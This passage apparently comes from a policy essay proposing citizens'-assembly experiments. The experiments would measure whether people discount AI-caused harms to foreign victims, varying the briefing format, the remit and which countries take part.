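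A second variation would give a broader remit to half of the groups that received each version, as in the test suggested for climate assemblies. If the gap between home and foreign victims shrank only under that remit, organisers could reduce the discount by rewording the remit. If the gap remained, they would have to look at members' values or sense of duty. In the groups with foreign victims, researchers could also put the location of the deaths on the first page of some briefings and in an annex of others. The difference between these groups' responses would show how much members overlook the location when nobody draws attention to it.

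The experiment should include at least one country that builds the most powerful AI systems and one that mostly imports them. It should also vary which foreign country is harmed, because people may give citizens of a rival less weight than citizens of an ally.

Hypothetical choices may still make people look kinder than they would be if jobs and money were at stake. A government could make the exercise more serious by promising to consider the answers when it sets real, separate limits for dangers that stay at home and dangers to other countries. Members would then know that a careless answer might affect someone.
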